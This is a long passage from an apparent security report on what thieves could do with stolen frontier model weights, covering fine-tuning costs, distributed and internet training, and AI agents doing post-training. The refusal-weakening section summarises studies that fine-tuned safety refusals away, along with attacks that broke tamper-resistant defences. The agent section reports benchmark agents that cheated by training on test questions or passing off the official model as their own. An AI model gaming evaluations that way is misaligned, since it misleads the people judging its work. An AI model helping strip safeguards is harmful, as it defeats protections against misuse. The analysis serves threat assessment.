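The uneven choice of experts also slows down offloading. In ordinary fine-tuning, the router's choices keep changing, so the program keeps copying different experts between the server's memory and the GPUs. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* proposes a group of "condenser" experts that stay on the GPU permanently. Training also moves more data than running the model does. With offloading, the program must copy each layer's weights to the GPU, send the gradients back, and update the precise copies of the weights, usually on the server's processor, which is much slower than the GPUs.

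### What people have fine-tuned on one machine

Yang and colleagues built OOM to reduce that traffic. They used it to fully fine-tune Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model with 256 experts per layer, on four H100s. OOM keeps each layer's weights and optimizer state in ordinary memory and streams them to the GPUs as needed. It also chooses some experts whose weights and optimizer state are worth keeping on the GPUs, which can then update them without sending anything back. With a batch of 32 texts of about 4,000 tokens each, a step took 8.48 seconds when OOM streamed every expert and 5.02 seconds when it kept the experts of 23 of the 40 layers on the GPUs. Keeping them there raised GPU memory use from 11 to 65 gigabytes per chip. The time spent on arithmetic barely changed, so nearly all of the speedup came from less waiting.

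That comparison is between two settings of the same program. Compared with FSDP2, a standard training tool also set to use ordinary memory, OOM was 1.58 times as fast on average on the H100s and 4.08 times as fast on four RTX 4090 gaming cards. After 500 steps, the model's prediction error on held-out text was within 0.11% of FSDP2's, so the speed did not come from less accurate training.

OOM also trained all the weights of a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on four H100s, with 1.7 terabytes of ordinary memory. The competing programs ran out of memory before finishing a step. The optimizer's numbers take up 12 bytes per weight, so Yang and colleagues' server, with about 2.2 terabytes, could hold them for a model of at most 180 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is more than fifteen times that size and would need 33.6 terabytes.

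For larger models, the measured cases all use LoRA. In *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration*, from November 2025, the Chinese developer group KVCache-AI describes fine-tuning the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on a workstation with two RTX 4090 cards. The cards held the attention layers in about 70 gigabytes of memory between them. The experts stayed in 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes of ordinary memory, and the processor computed their forward and backward passes. A training step of 8,192 tokens took 203 seconds.

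The table shows the speeds, and how long each set-up would take to go once through 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 short examples.

| Model | What was trained | Hardware | Tokens/s | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | all weights | 4 H100 | up to 47,000 | 4 minutes |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | all weights | 4 RTX 4090 | 11,600 | 14 minutes |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | all weights | 4 H100 | 10,900 | 15 minutes |
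| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | LoRA | 2 RTX 4090 | 40 | 69 hours |

Most of the drop in the last row comes from doing the experts' arithmetic on a processor. When Yang and colleagues ran a later version of KVCache-AI's program on their own 35-billion-parameter test, it was 26 to 63 times slower than OOM.

KVCache-AI's change log lists fine-tuning support for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, but gives no speeds. By a rough estimate, the same workstation would fine-tune Kimi K3 at about 17 tokens per second and need a week for 10 million tokens, because each token uses about 49 billion expert weights, compared with 20 billion in DeepSeek-V3. It would also need software that trains through 4-bit experts, because the experts would take up more than 5 terabytes at 16 bits.

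Renting makes more sense. vLLM's developers measured more than 2,000 tokens per second per chip for Kimi K3, most of them probably prompt tokens. Training on a token takes around three times as much arithmetic as reading it. Even if a B300 node trained at a tenth of that reading speed, it would get through 10 million tokens in under two hours, for about $80. A single LoRA run therefore costs little compared with the work of getting the software ready. LMSYS added Kimi K3 to Miles, a program for post-training large models, on the day of the release. Nobody will do that for a stolen model, and a small mistake in the backward pass is harder to notice than a forward pass that produces nonsense.

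### Weakening refusals

A model's refusals are easier to change than its knowledge. The developer adds them late in training, after the model has acquired its knowledge, without removing it.

The first studies fine-tuned mid-sized models on small budgets. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used one GPU and less than $200 to reduce refusals in Meta's Llama 2 70B to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, while the model kept its general abilities. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov did the same to Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single GPU.

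Two companies published results from fine-tuning larger models in 2025. In February, the search company Perplexity released a version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 that answered questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, and reported that its reasoning scores had barely changed. In August, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests so they could estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on graduate-level science questions.

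Both companies had enough hardware and staff, so these results are weak evidence about what a lone hobbyist could do with a model that size. But they don't suggest that refusals become harder to remove as models grow. The main expense is a machine that can hold the weights, which the thief needs anyway to run the model.

The separate programs that companies use to screen requests and answers are no obstacle either, since, as Nevo noted, nobody monitors a stolen copy. Developers also keep internal "helpful-only" versions of their models, trained not to refuse requests so that they can test for dangerous abilities. A thief who stole one of these versions would have no refusals to remove.

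### Making safeguards hard to remove

Some researchers have tried to build models that resist this kind of fine-tuning. One of the best-known methods is TAR, published in 2024, in which the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes little progress. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. A few months later, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested TAR and a similar method and found that small changes to the attack, some as minor as reordering the training examples, often broke protection that had held against the attacks the designers tried.

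Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining has held up better, because fine-tuning cannot bring back what a model never learned. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models still did badly on that subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. Earlier defences had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects.

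At OOM's speeds, fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes little computing. A filtered model is protected because text of this kind is scarce and takes expertise to recognise. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. An agent with a search tool could supply much of it.

Filtering is less complete in practice than in a designed experiment. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its pretraining data closed a third of the gap between a model's score on harmful questions and random guessing. Skills that are both useful and harmful are also much harder to filter out. A company that sells a coding agent cannot remove knowledge of how software fails, so filtering would do little to stop someone from using a stolen model to break into computers.

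### Adding a skill

Teaching a model something new is harder to judge, because a small amount of training can bring out an ability the model already had. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions. The training used 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about $20 worth of rented time, and the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen model on a lot of mathematics, so the 1,000 examples probably taught it to reason at greater length more than they taught it mathematics.

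KVCache-AI's medical test has a similar problem. LoRA fine-tuning raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about African medicine from 58% to 79%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 6% to 48%. Six percent is worse than guessing, so at least the smaller model must have been failing to give answers in the expected form, and part of its gain came from learning that form. KVCache-AI describes these results as evidence that the system works, and does not draw wider conclusions from datasets of 20,000 examples or fewer.

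OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b is the best public evidence on whether fine-tuning can add dangerous skills. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and trained it on biology and hacking challenges, but it still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was then a few months old. A capable developer with its own model, good tools and a clear target could not raise a weaker model to the level of a stronger one. A thief with a stolen frontier model has less need to add skills, since the model already has most of the useful ones.

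Costs rise quickly beyond a few thousand examples. Modern post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. For 100,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the model would have to generate a billion tokens. At the 1,759 tokens per second that Openzeka measured for Kimi K3 on a busy B300 node, this would take about 6.6 days and cost $7,200, before any training. Developers run many times more than that. In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026), who leads an organisation building open models, argues that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining did at the beginning of 2023.

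A thief with a few thousand dollars can adapt a stolen model to a narrow task. Repeating all of the developer's post-training costs far more, but the thief has no reason to do it because the stolen file already contains the result.

### Whether it still takes an expert

Someone has to choose the data, write the training program and fix it when it crashes. AI agents can now do much of this. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one H100 GPU, ten hours, internet access and a small base model, meaning one that had only been pretrained. The agents started with no code or training data and had to make the model as good as possible at one of seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, coding, function calling (using software tools correctly), creative writing and health advice. Pairing each test with each of four base models, which had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters,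 gave 28 tasks. GPU time cost up to about $30 per task.

In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It found a dataset online, wrote a filter to keep test questions out of the training data, and started a training run that was too slow to finish in time. It lost almost six hours to that run, then cut the data to a tenth and tried again. After fixing an error caused by a missing file, it trained once more. Gemma went from solving none of the test problems to solving 37%. Using Claude cost $4.62.

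Scores have risen quickly. The overall score is a weighted average over the seven tests. The top line of the table gives the score of the developers' official post-trained versions of the base models. Rank and colleagues published the scores up to Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and Moonshot AI reported the others in July.

| Who did the post-training | Score |
|---|---|
| The base models' developers | 51.1 |
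| Claude Fable 5 | 41.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Nobody (base models as they were) | 7.5 |

In March, the best agent had closed about a third of the score gap between the untrained models and the official ones. By July, Claude Fable 5 had closed more than three quarters. The March results were weaker than they look, because the untrained models scored 18.1 when the prompt included a few worked examples. The newest agents score well above that. Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on H20s, which are slower than the H100 used in the official test, so their scores may be too low.

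AI agents have already fine-tuned models to outperform the developers' own versions on narrow tasks. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's official version. The comparison favors the agent, because it was training for one test while Google was building a general assistant. But a thief who wants a stolen model to do one job well would have the same advantage.

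Improving a model across many skills remains harder. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to an overall score of 36.5, against 44.8 for the official version. Its version scored higher on function calling (93.5 against 84.0) but much lower on creative writing (13.6 against 49.2). A program can check function-calling answers, and an agent can improve by trial and error much more easily when it gets a clear score after each attempt.

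Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored well enough that a thief could rely on an open-weight agent here too, but a small model on a home computer would not be good enough. *AutoTrainess* (2026), which builds tools for such agents, tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and got poor results.

Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, or by downloading the official post-trained model and submitting it as their own. A person with no experience of training models might miss this and accept the high score.

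PostTrainBench doesn't test the hard parts of fine-tuning a stolen frontier model, which are fitting it into memory, training through 4-bit weights, and writing a correct backward pass for a design with no public code. Its models are at least 700 times smaller than Kimi K3, and free software to train them already exists. More open-ended research also still seems to be beyond agents. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early results from a new test called InnovationEval. As with running a stolen model, much depends on the design. An agent could probably replace most of the expertise needed for a simple LoRA run on a familiar design, but not on a new one.

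## Why does training a large model need a datacenter?

Fine-tuning Kimi K3 for a narrow task takes a few million tokens of text and, with LoRA, one rented server. Retraining changes all of a model's weights and uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more. It can mean continuing pretraining on new text, large-scale reinforcement learning, or training a new model from scratch.

### What stolen weights save

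Continued pretraining gives a finished model newer or more specialised knowledge. It starts from the existing weights, so a thief avoids the cost of the original pretraining. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, lawfully continued the pretraining of another company's open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, on text that was mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). In Cursor's tests on a smaller Qwen model, the extra pretraining made the reinforcement learning work better.

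The thief still needs text, a working training program and the optimizer state, the running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. Developers save that state in their training checkpoints but have no reason to load it onto the servers that answer customers. It also takes up a lot of space. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from the American company Reflection. Each full checkpoint from its pretraining was 7.7 terabytes, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), while the weights alone would be 1 terabyte at 16 bits.

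Losing the optimizer state does little harm, though. With Beam's settings, at least 90% of each running average in that state came from the latest 22 of about 473,000 training steps, so a thief could rebuild the averages almost at once. Good text is much harder to replace. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages, plus code and scientific documents, and ended up with 13.7 trillion unique tokens.

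In reinforcement learning, the thief again skips pretraining, but the weights do not include the tasks, the programs that grade the attempts, or the sandboxes (isolated virtual computers where the model can try things out). Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes to train and evaluate Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article by genaiassembling.

Training from scratch begins with random weights, so the stolen ones save almost no computing. The thief can still copy the model's design and use the model to write or grade training text, which amounts to distillation. Training from scratch makes sense only for someone who wants a larger or very different model.

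### How long the arithmetic takes

For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations (additions or multiplications) per active parameter, and the backward pass takes about four more:

total operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

time ≈ total operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization × goodput)

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches during training. Goodput is the share of training time spent on work that the final model keeps. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the same two corrections to estimate the computing a model will consume from its operation count.

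The formula gives 20 days for Beam's pretraining, which took 21.9 days. Reflection trained the model, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. That requires 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Reflection used 6,144 GB300 chips, each with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Utilization averaged 18% and goodput was 77%.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Suppose someone tried to repeat that on 100 RTX 5090 gaming cards, each with a peak speed of about 100 trillion operations per second, and kept a fifth of that speed overall:

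3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (100 × 10¹⁴ × 0.2) = 1.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 600 years

Even at full speed, the run would take 120 years. The cards would also have only half the memory needed for full training of a model this size. Nobody would start such a run, because someone who waited a few years for faster chips would finish sooner. Epoch AI has used trends in hardware and training methods to estimate the longest run worth doing.

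Continuing the pretraining of a stolen model is far more realistic. Training Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on a trillion new tokens would take about 6.2 × 10²³ operations. The twenty B300 servers needed for full training of Kimi K3 would take about 100 days at a fifth of their peak speed, and renting them at DigitalOcean's rate would cost about $2.2 million. A state or a company could easily pay for this, and a rich criminal group might be able to. The estimate assumes that the thief's training software is about as good as Reflection's.

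### What recent runs used

The table lists training budgets that developers published between August and November 2026. The rents are based on the cheapest rate for each kind of chip in the earlier section on renting, with a GB300 treated as a B300.

| Training run | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model for Indian languages, continued pretraining to reinforcement learning | H200s, number not given | not given | 53,000 | $205,000 |
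| A.X K2, pretraining (planned) | 512 B200s | 70 days | 860,000 | $3 million |
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 GB300s | 21.9 days | 3.2 million | $18 million |
| Beam, reinforcement learning | about 10,500 GB300s | 4 weeks | 7.1 million | $40 million |

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes the run that used the least compute, which started from an existing model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the pretraining budget for A.X K2, a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters. A.X K2 is in the same size range as Beam, but its pretraining budget was about a quarter as many chip-hours, on older chips.

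Beam's reinforcement learning used more than twice as many chip-hours as its pretraining, and its scores were still rising at the end. Other developers spend much less. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the larger of two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi and $0.9 million for the smaller. A thief could therefore spend almost any amount on this stage, and would get a better model by spending more.

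Published budgets usually leave out experiments and failed runs, as the figures for the Indian-language model do. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that building a synthetic training dataset and its accompanying models took 16,044 H100-hours, of which only 6,145 went on producing the final data. The rest went on development. A thief who also had the developer's training code and settings could skip much of that work.

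Developers of closed models publish much less. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. That is 150 times the compute of Beam's pretraining, and would take the twenty B300 servers about 220 years. Newer closed models may well have taken more, since Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

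### Why the chips need fast connections

The chips have to exchange data many times in every training step, so ten thousand of them spread around the world are not as good as ten thousand in one building. The formula does not account for this.

Chips exchange gradients because they work on different text. In each step, Beam's 6,144 chips processed about 50 million tokens, or 8,192 per chip. The text on each chip gives a slightly different gradient, so the chips add up their gradients before the optimizer changes the weights. Otherwise the copies of the model on different chips would end up with different weights.

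The chips also have to exchange data because one chip cannot hold the model. As when running a model, developers can split the layers between groups of chips or cut each table of weights into slices. With Beam's 8,192 tokens per chip, splitting the layers means sending only about 84 megabytes of hidden states forward to the next group and the same amount of gradients back. Slicing the tables requires several exchanges per layer.

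Mixture of experts adds the heaviest traffic. Beam has 256 experts in each of 49 layers, spread over the chips, and the router picks eight for each token. In each of those layers, a chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold their experts and then collects the results. The backward pass repeats both transfers in reverse. A token's hidden state takes up about 10 kilobytes at 16 bits, so each chip sends roughly:

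8,192 tokens × 8 experts × 10 KB × 4 transfers × 49 layers ≈ 131 GB per step

Suppose 64 chips in one rack together hold a copy of the model. A gradient for all 501 billion weights takes up about 1 terabyte at 16 bits, or 16 gigabytes per chip. Each chip sends about that much twice, once to add up the gradients and once to share the updated weights. The table compares three connections for this traffic. The home connection is a very good one, at 1 gigabit per second in both directions.

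| Sent by each chip in one step | Amount | Within a rack, 900 GB/s | Between racks, 50 GB/s | Home connection, 0.125 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and results for experts | 131 GB | 0.15 s | 2.6 s | 17.5 minutes |
| Gradients and weights | 31 GB | 0.03 s | 0.6 s | 4 minutes |

At Beam's steady speed, a whole training step took about 2.4 seconds. Sending the traffic between experts over the links between racks would take longer than that, so Reflection kept each set of experts inside one rack. Only the gradients needed to cross between racks, and the chips could send much of that data while still calculating. Over home connections, the transfers for all 473,000 steps would take nearly 20 years.

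A faster home connection would not remove the delay. The experts require 196 separate exchanges per step, four in each of the 49 layers. If each exchange is delayed by 50 milliseconds, the chips would spend about ten seconds per step waiting for data, even with unlimited bandwidth.

Distance slows communication between chips even inside a company's own network. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that at Meta, the delay between chips is 7 times as long across racks as within a rack, and 30 times as long across buildings. The Meta team therefore keeps each copy of the model within one building and sends only gradients between buildings. Each training step takes about 20 seconds, which leaves more time for the slower links. The next section covers methods that exchange data far less often.

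### When one chip fails

In this kind of training, every chip waits for the others at every step, so one that crashes stops the run and one that slows down delays all the others. The best-known record is from Meta's Llama 3 training, which was interrupted 466 times during 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Of those interruptions, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30% to faulty GPUs and their links and 17% to faulty GPU memory. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software restarted most of the jobs automatically.

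To restart, the chips load the latest checkpoint and repeat whatever they did after saving it. Reflection saved one every 250 steps, or about every ten minutes. Beam's pretraining recovered from 103 interruptions, and the median wait before training resumed was 9.7 minutes. The chips then needed another 34 minutes to reach 90% of full speed, so a typical restart took about an hour. In 19 cases the run crashed again before reaching full speed. Reflection kept two engineers on call throughout. By adjusting its alarms, checkpoint schedule and detection of faulty hardware, it raised goodput from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the run.

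As the number of chips grows, failures become more frequent and restarts take longer. Salpekar and colleagues found that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for training. In their method, only the copy of the model that uses the failed chip restarts, while the other 10 to 20 copies keep training. The restarted copy fetches the current weights from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, after which all the copies match again. This cuts the delay to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

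Some faults don't stop the run. In silent data corruption, a chip makes a wrong calculation without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion, jumped by more than ten million. The team found the faulty server by working out which machine held those weights. They spent from several hours to several days on each investigation of such faults.

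### Small clusters and unreliable machines

A small cluster has far fewer failures. The best recent record comes from Lablup, a South Korean company that manages the cluster where another company trained a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 B200s. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average of 56 hours between abnormal stops. The next table compares this with the larger runs, assuming eight chips per server for Meta's recent job.

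| Run | Chips | Average time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 3 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta, recent job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 29,000 |
| Lablup's cluster | 480 | 56 hours | 27,000 |

At these rates, a thief with 160 chips would face an interruption every one to three weeks, and losing an hour each time would hardly matter. Interruptions could be several times as frequent on older hardware. Meta had more than 40 in two weeks when it trained its OPT model on 992 A100s, or about one for every 8,300 chip-hours, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

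Checkpoints on a small cluster are cheap too. A standard formula gives the best interval between them:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

On Lablup's cluster, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds, so the best interval was about 45 minutes. The team saved only every 134 minutes, but checkpoints and repeated work took up just 2.2% of the training time. Restarts were a bigger problem, since reloading took 33 minutes on average and the software's automatic restarts resumed training in only 4 of 12 cases.

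Slow machines are harder to spot than broken ones. Three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of the times a server was left out of a training job, often because operators suspected it was slowing the others down. Lablup also cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which slow machines affected 59% of large jobs and delayed them by about 35% on average.

A thief with a mixture of second-hand or borrowed cards would have this problem from the start. If every card gets the same amount of work, the faster ones have to wait for the slowest. The thief can give slower cards less work, but then has to measure each card and adjust the split whenever one overheats or is replaced. Home computers also go offline for ordinary reasons. If each of 100 machines dropped out once a week, the run would stop every 1.7 hours on average. With half an hour to recover each time, it would lose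 about 30% of its time, not counting any work it had to repeat.

Failures disrupt reinforcement learning much less, because most of the chips aren't training the model. In Beam's run, about 80% of them only ran the model to generate attempts at tasks. When one of those servers failed, the others continued and the software retried the lost attempts from the beginning. About 16% of the failures were among the chips that did the training, and those forced the whole job to restart.

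The servers that generate attempts need fast links inside each server or rack, but they need only an updated copy of the weights from the training chips. Reflection's servers received a copy in 12 seconds. A copy of Beam at one byte per weight would take just over an hour over the home connection in the table, which would slow the learning but not stop it.

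## Can a large model be trained over the internet?

Ordinary training sends gradients between chips at every step, which is far too slow over home connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, this way. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, the exchange for one step would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Several small companies have trained models of up to 72 billion parameters over the internet by having their machines exchange data less often and send much less each time.

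### Training alone for many steps

Most of these companies use some version of DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). The method works with sites, which are groups of chips that have fast links to each other and slow links to everyone else. Each site holds a full copy of the model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the same loop, which goes as follows:

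1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, with an ordinary optimizer such as Adam.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to the starting weights, and every site begins the next round from the result.

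In symbols:

change at one site = starting weights − weights after training alone

new weights = starting weights − outer learning rate × average change

Suppose a weight starts at 0.500, and two sites move it to 0.512 and 0.504. Subtracting each new value from the old one gives −0.012 and −0.004, which average −0.008. With an outer learning rate of 1, the outer optimizer subtracts this average from 0.500 to get 0.508. It usually also has momentum, which adds part of the change from earlier rounds, so a weight moves faster if the sites keep pushing it the same way.

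In the original tests, training across eight sites with 500 times less communication worked as well as ordinary training. Quality falls as the number of sites grows, because during each round the sites change their copies of the weights in different directions. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a datacenter to train an equally good model.

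### Sending less each time

The company Covenant AI combined DiLoCo with heavy compression to train a 72-billion-parameter model. Stored at 32 bits each, the changes to 72 billion weights take up 288 gigabytes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain how they shrank this. Each site cuts its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Every number it sends takes 2 bits for the rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block:

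(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The changes therefore shrink by a factor of 146, to about 2 gigabytes. Each site saves what it left out and adds 95% of it to the next round's changes, so a small but steady change eventually gets sent.

The table shows the effect for one site with a very good home connection (1 gigabit per second). Covenant-72B's participants exchanged changes every 30 steps, and each step took about 40 seconds of computing.

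| What the site sends | Size | Average per training step | Sending time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, every step | 288 GB | 288 GB | 38 minutes |
| Full change, every 30 steps | 288 GB | 9.6 GB | 77 seconds |
| Compressed change, every 30 steps | 2 GB | 66 MB | half a second |

Each site also has to download the changes from all the others. With 20 sites, that is about 37 gigabytes per round, which takes five minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Lidin and colleagues report only 70 seconds of communication per round with connections capped at 500 megabits per second, but the downloads alone should have taken ten minutes at that speed. Seventy seconds would roughly fit 500 mega*bytes* per second, so the participants probably had much faster connections than a home does.

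Sites can also keep computing while they exchange data. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) does this by exchanging different parts of the model at different times. When changes to the model are rounded to 4 bits, this method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training, according to Epoch AI.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presented a version of DiLoCo for training across distant data centers. The sites run independently, so a failure at one doesn't stop the rest. According to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centers, compared with 198 for ordinary methods. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, it kept 88% of its training efficiency, while the ordinary method kept 27%. A good home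 connection reaches 0.84 gigabits per second, but each of the eight sites was a data center.

### Splitting one model across many machines

DiLoCo requires each site to hold and train a whole copy of the model, which takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or more than a terabyte for 72 billion weights. Someone with a gaming card can contribute only if the model is split across machines.

Pluralis Research, a company that builds software for training models over the internet, used this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, in a public run in May and June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The company split the model's 32 layers into seven stages, and each machine held one stage. A coordinating program sent each piece of text through one machine per stage, then sent the gradients back along the same path.

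A text of 4,096 tokens normally produces 84 megabytes of data to send from one stage to the next, which takes 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the layers so that their output varies in only about a hundredth as many directions, which allows the data to be compressed by a factor of 100 without loss. Machines running the same stage also averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background, which takes 400 times less traffic than averaging all of them at every step.

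A thief could not easily use the first of these savings, because a finished model does not have layers of that design. For Kimi K3, a machine in the middle of the chain would send 59 megabytes forward and 59 back for each 4,096-token text. At 700 megabits per second, about the median download speed of Pluralis's contributors, that takes 1.3 seconds. A single chain of machines would need about ten years to process a trillion tokens. To finish in one year, the thief would need roughly 1,000 cards, each with more than 60 gigabytes of memory to hold one layer. Home uploads are usually slower than downloads, so the thief would need more cards than that.

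### The runs so far

The table lists four pretraining runs. The operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the formula of six operations per parameter and token.

| Run | Parameters | Operations | Machines | Hardware | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 servers, 112 H100s | datacenter | computing 82% of the time |
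| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | not given | datacenter | not given |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 servers on average, at least 8 B200s each | datacenter | computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | about 60 outside machines at once, plus 44 of its own | mostly consumer cards | 63% of a datacenter's output per unit of computing power |

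INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, and its servers exchanged changes to the model every 100 steps, rounded to 8 bits. They computed for 38 minutes and then spent seven or eight minutes synchronizing. Consilience was trained on Psyche, Nous Research's network, where machines exchanged heavily compressed updates at every step. Consilience has 40 billion parameters, and training one copy takes about 640 gigabytes of memory, so participants needed datacenter servers. The companies behind both runs chose who could take part.

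Anyone with a suitable server, which costs $400,000 or more to buy, could join the Covenant-72B training run. The run used about 135 B200s at a time and, at the published settings, must have taken about 80 days. Renting that many chips for that long at Vultr's price would cost around $900,000.

Only Pluralis-8B could loosely be described as running mainly on consumer cards. Of the outside machines, 55% had RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 gaming cards, and the rest had workstation cards or a datacenter card, the L40S. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which few home computers have, so many contributors were probably renting servers. Pluralis's own machines provided 30% of the computing power and ran the first and last stages. The whole network had about as much computing power as 40 H100s. Since it was 63% as efficient as a cluster, 25 H100s in one place could have done the same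 work in the same 40 days, for about $38,000 at the median rent.

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on their model, the two earlier internet-trained models and three that other developers trained in datacenters. In the HellaSwag test, a model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage.

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |
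| LLaMA-2-7B | datacenter | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| Consilience | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | datacenter | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | datacenter | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

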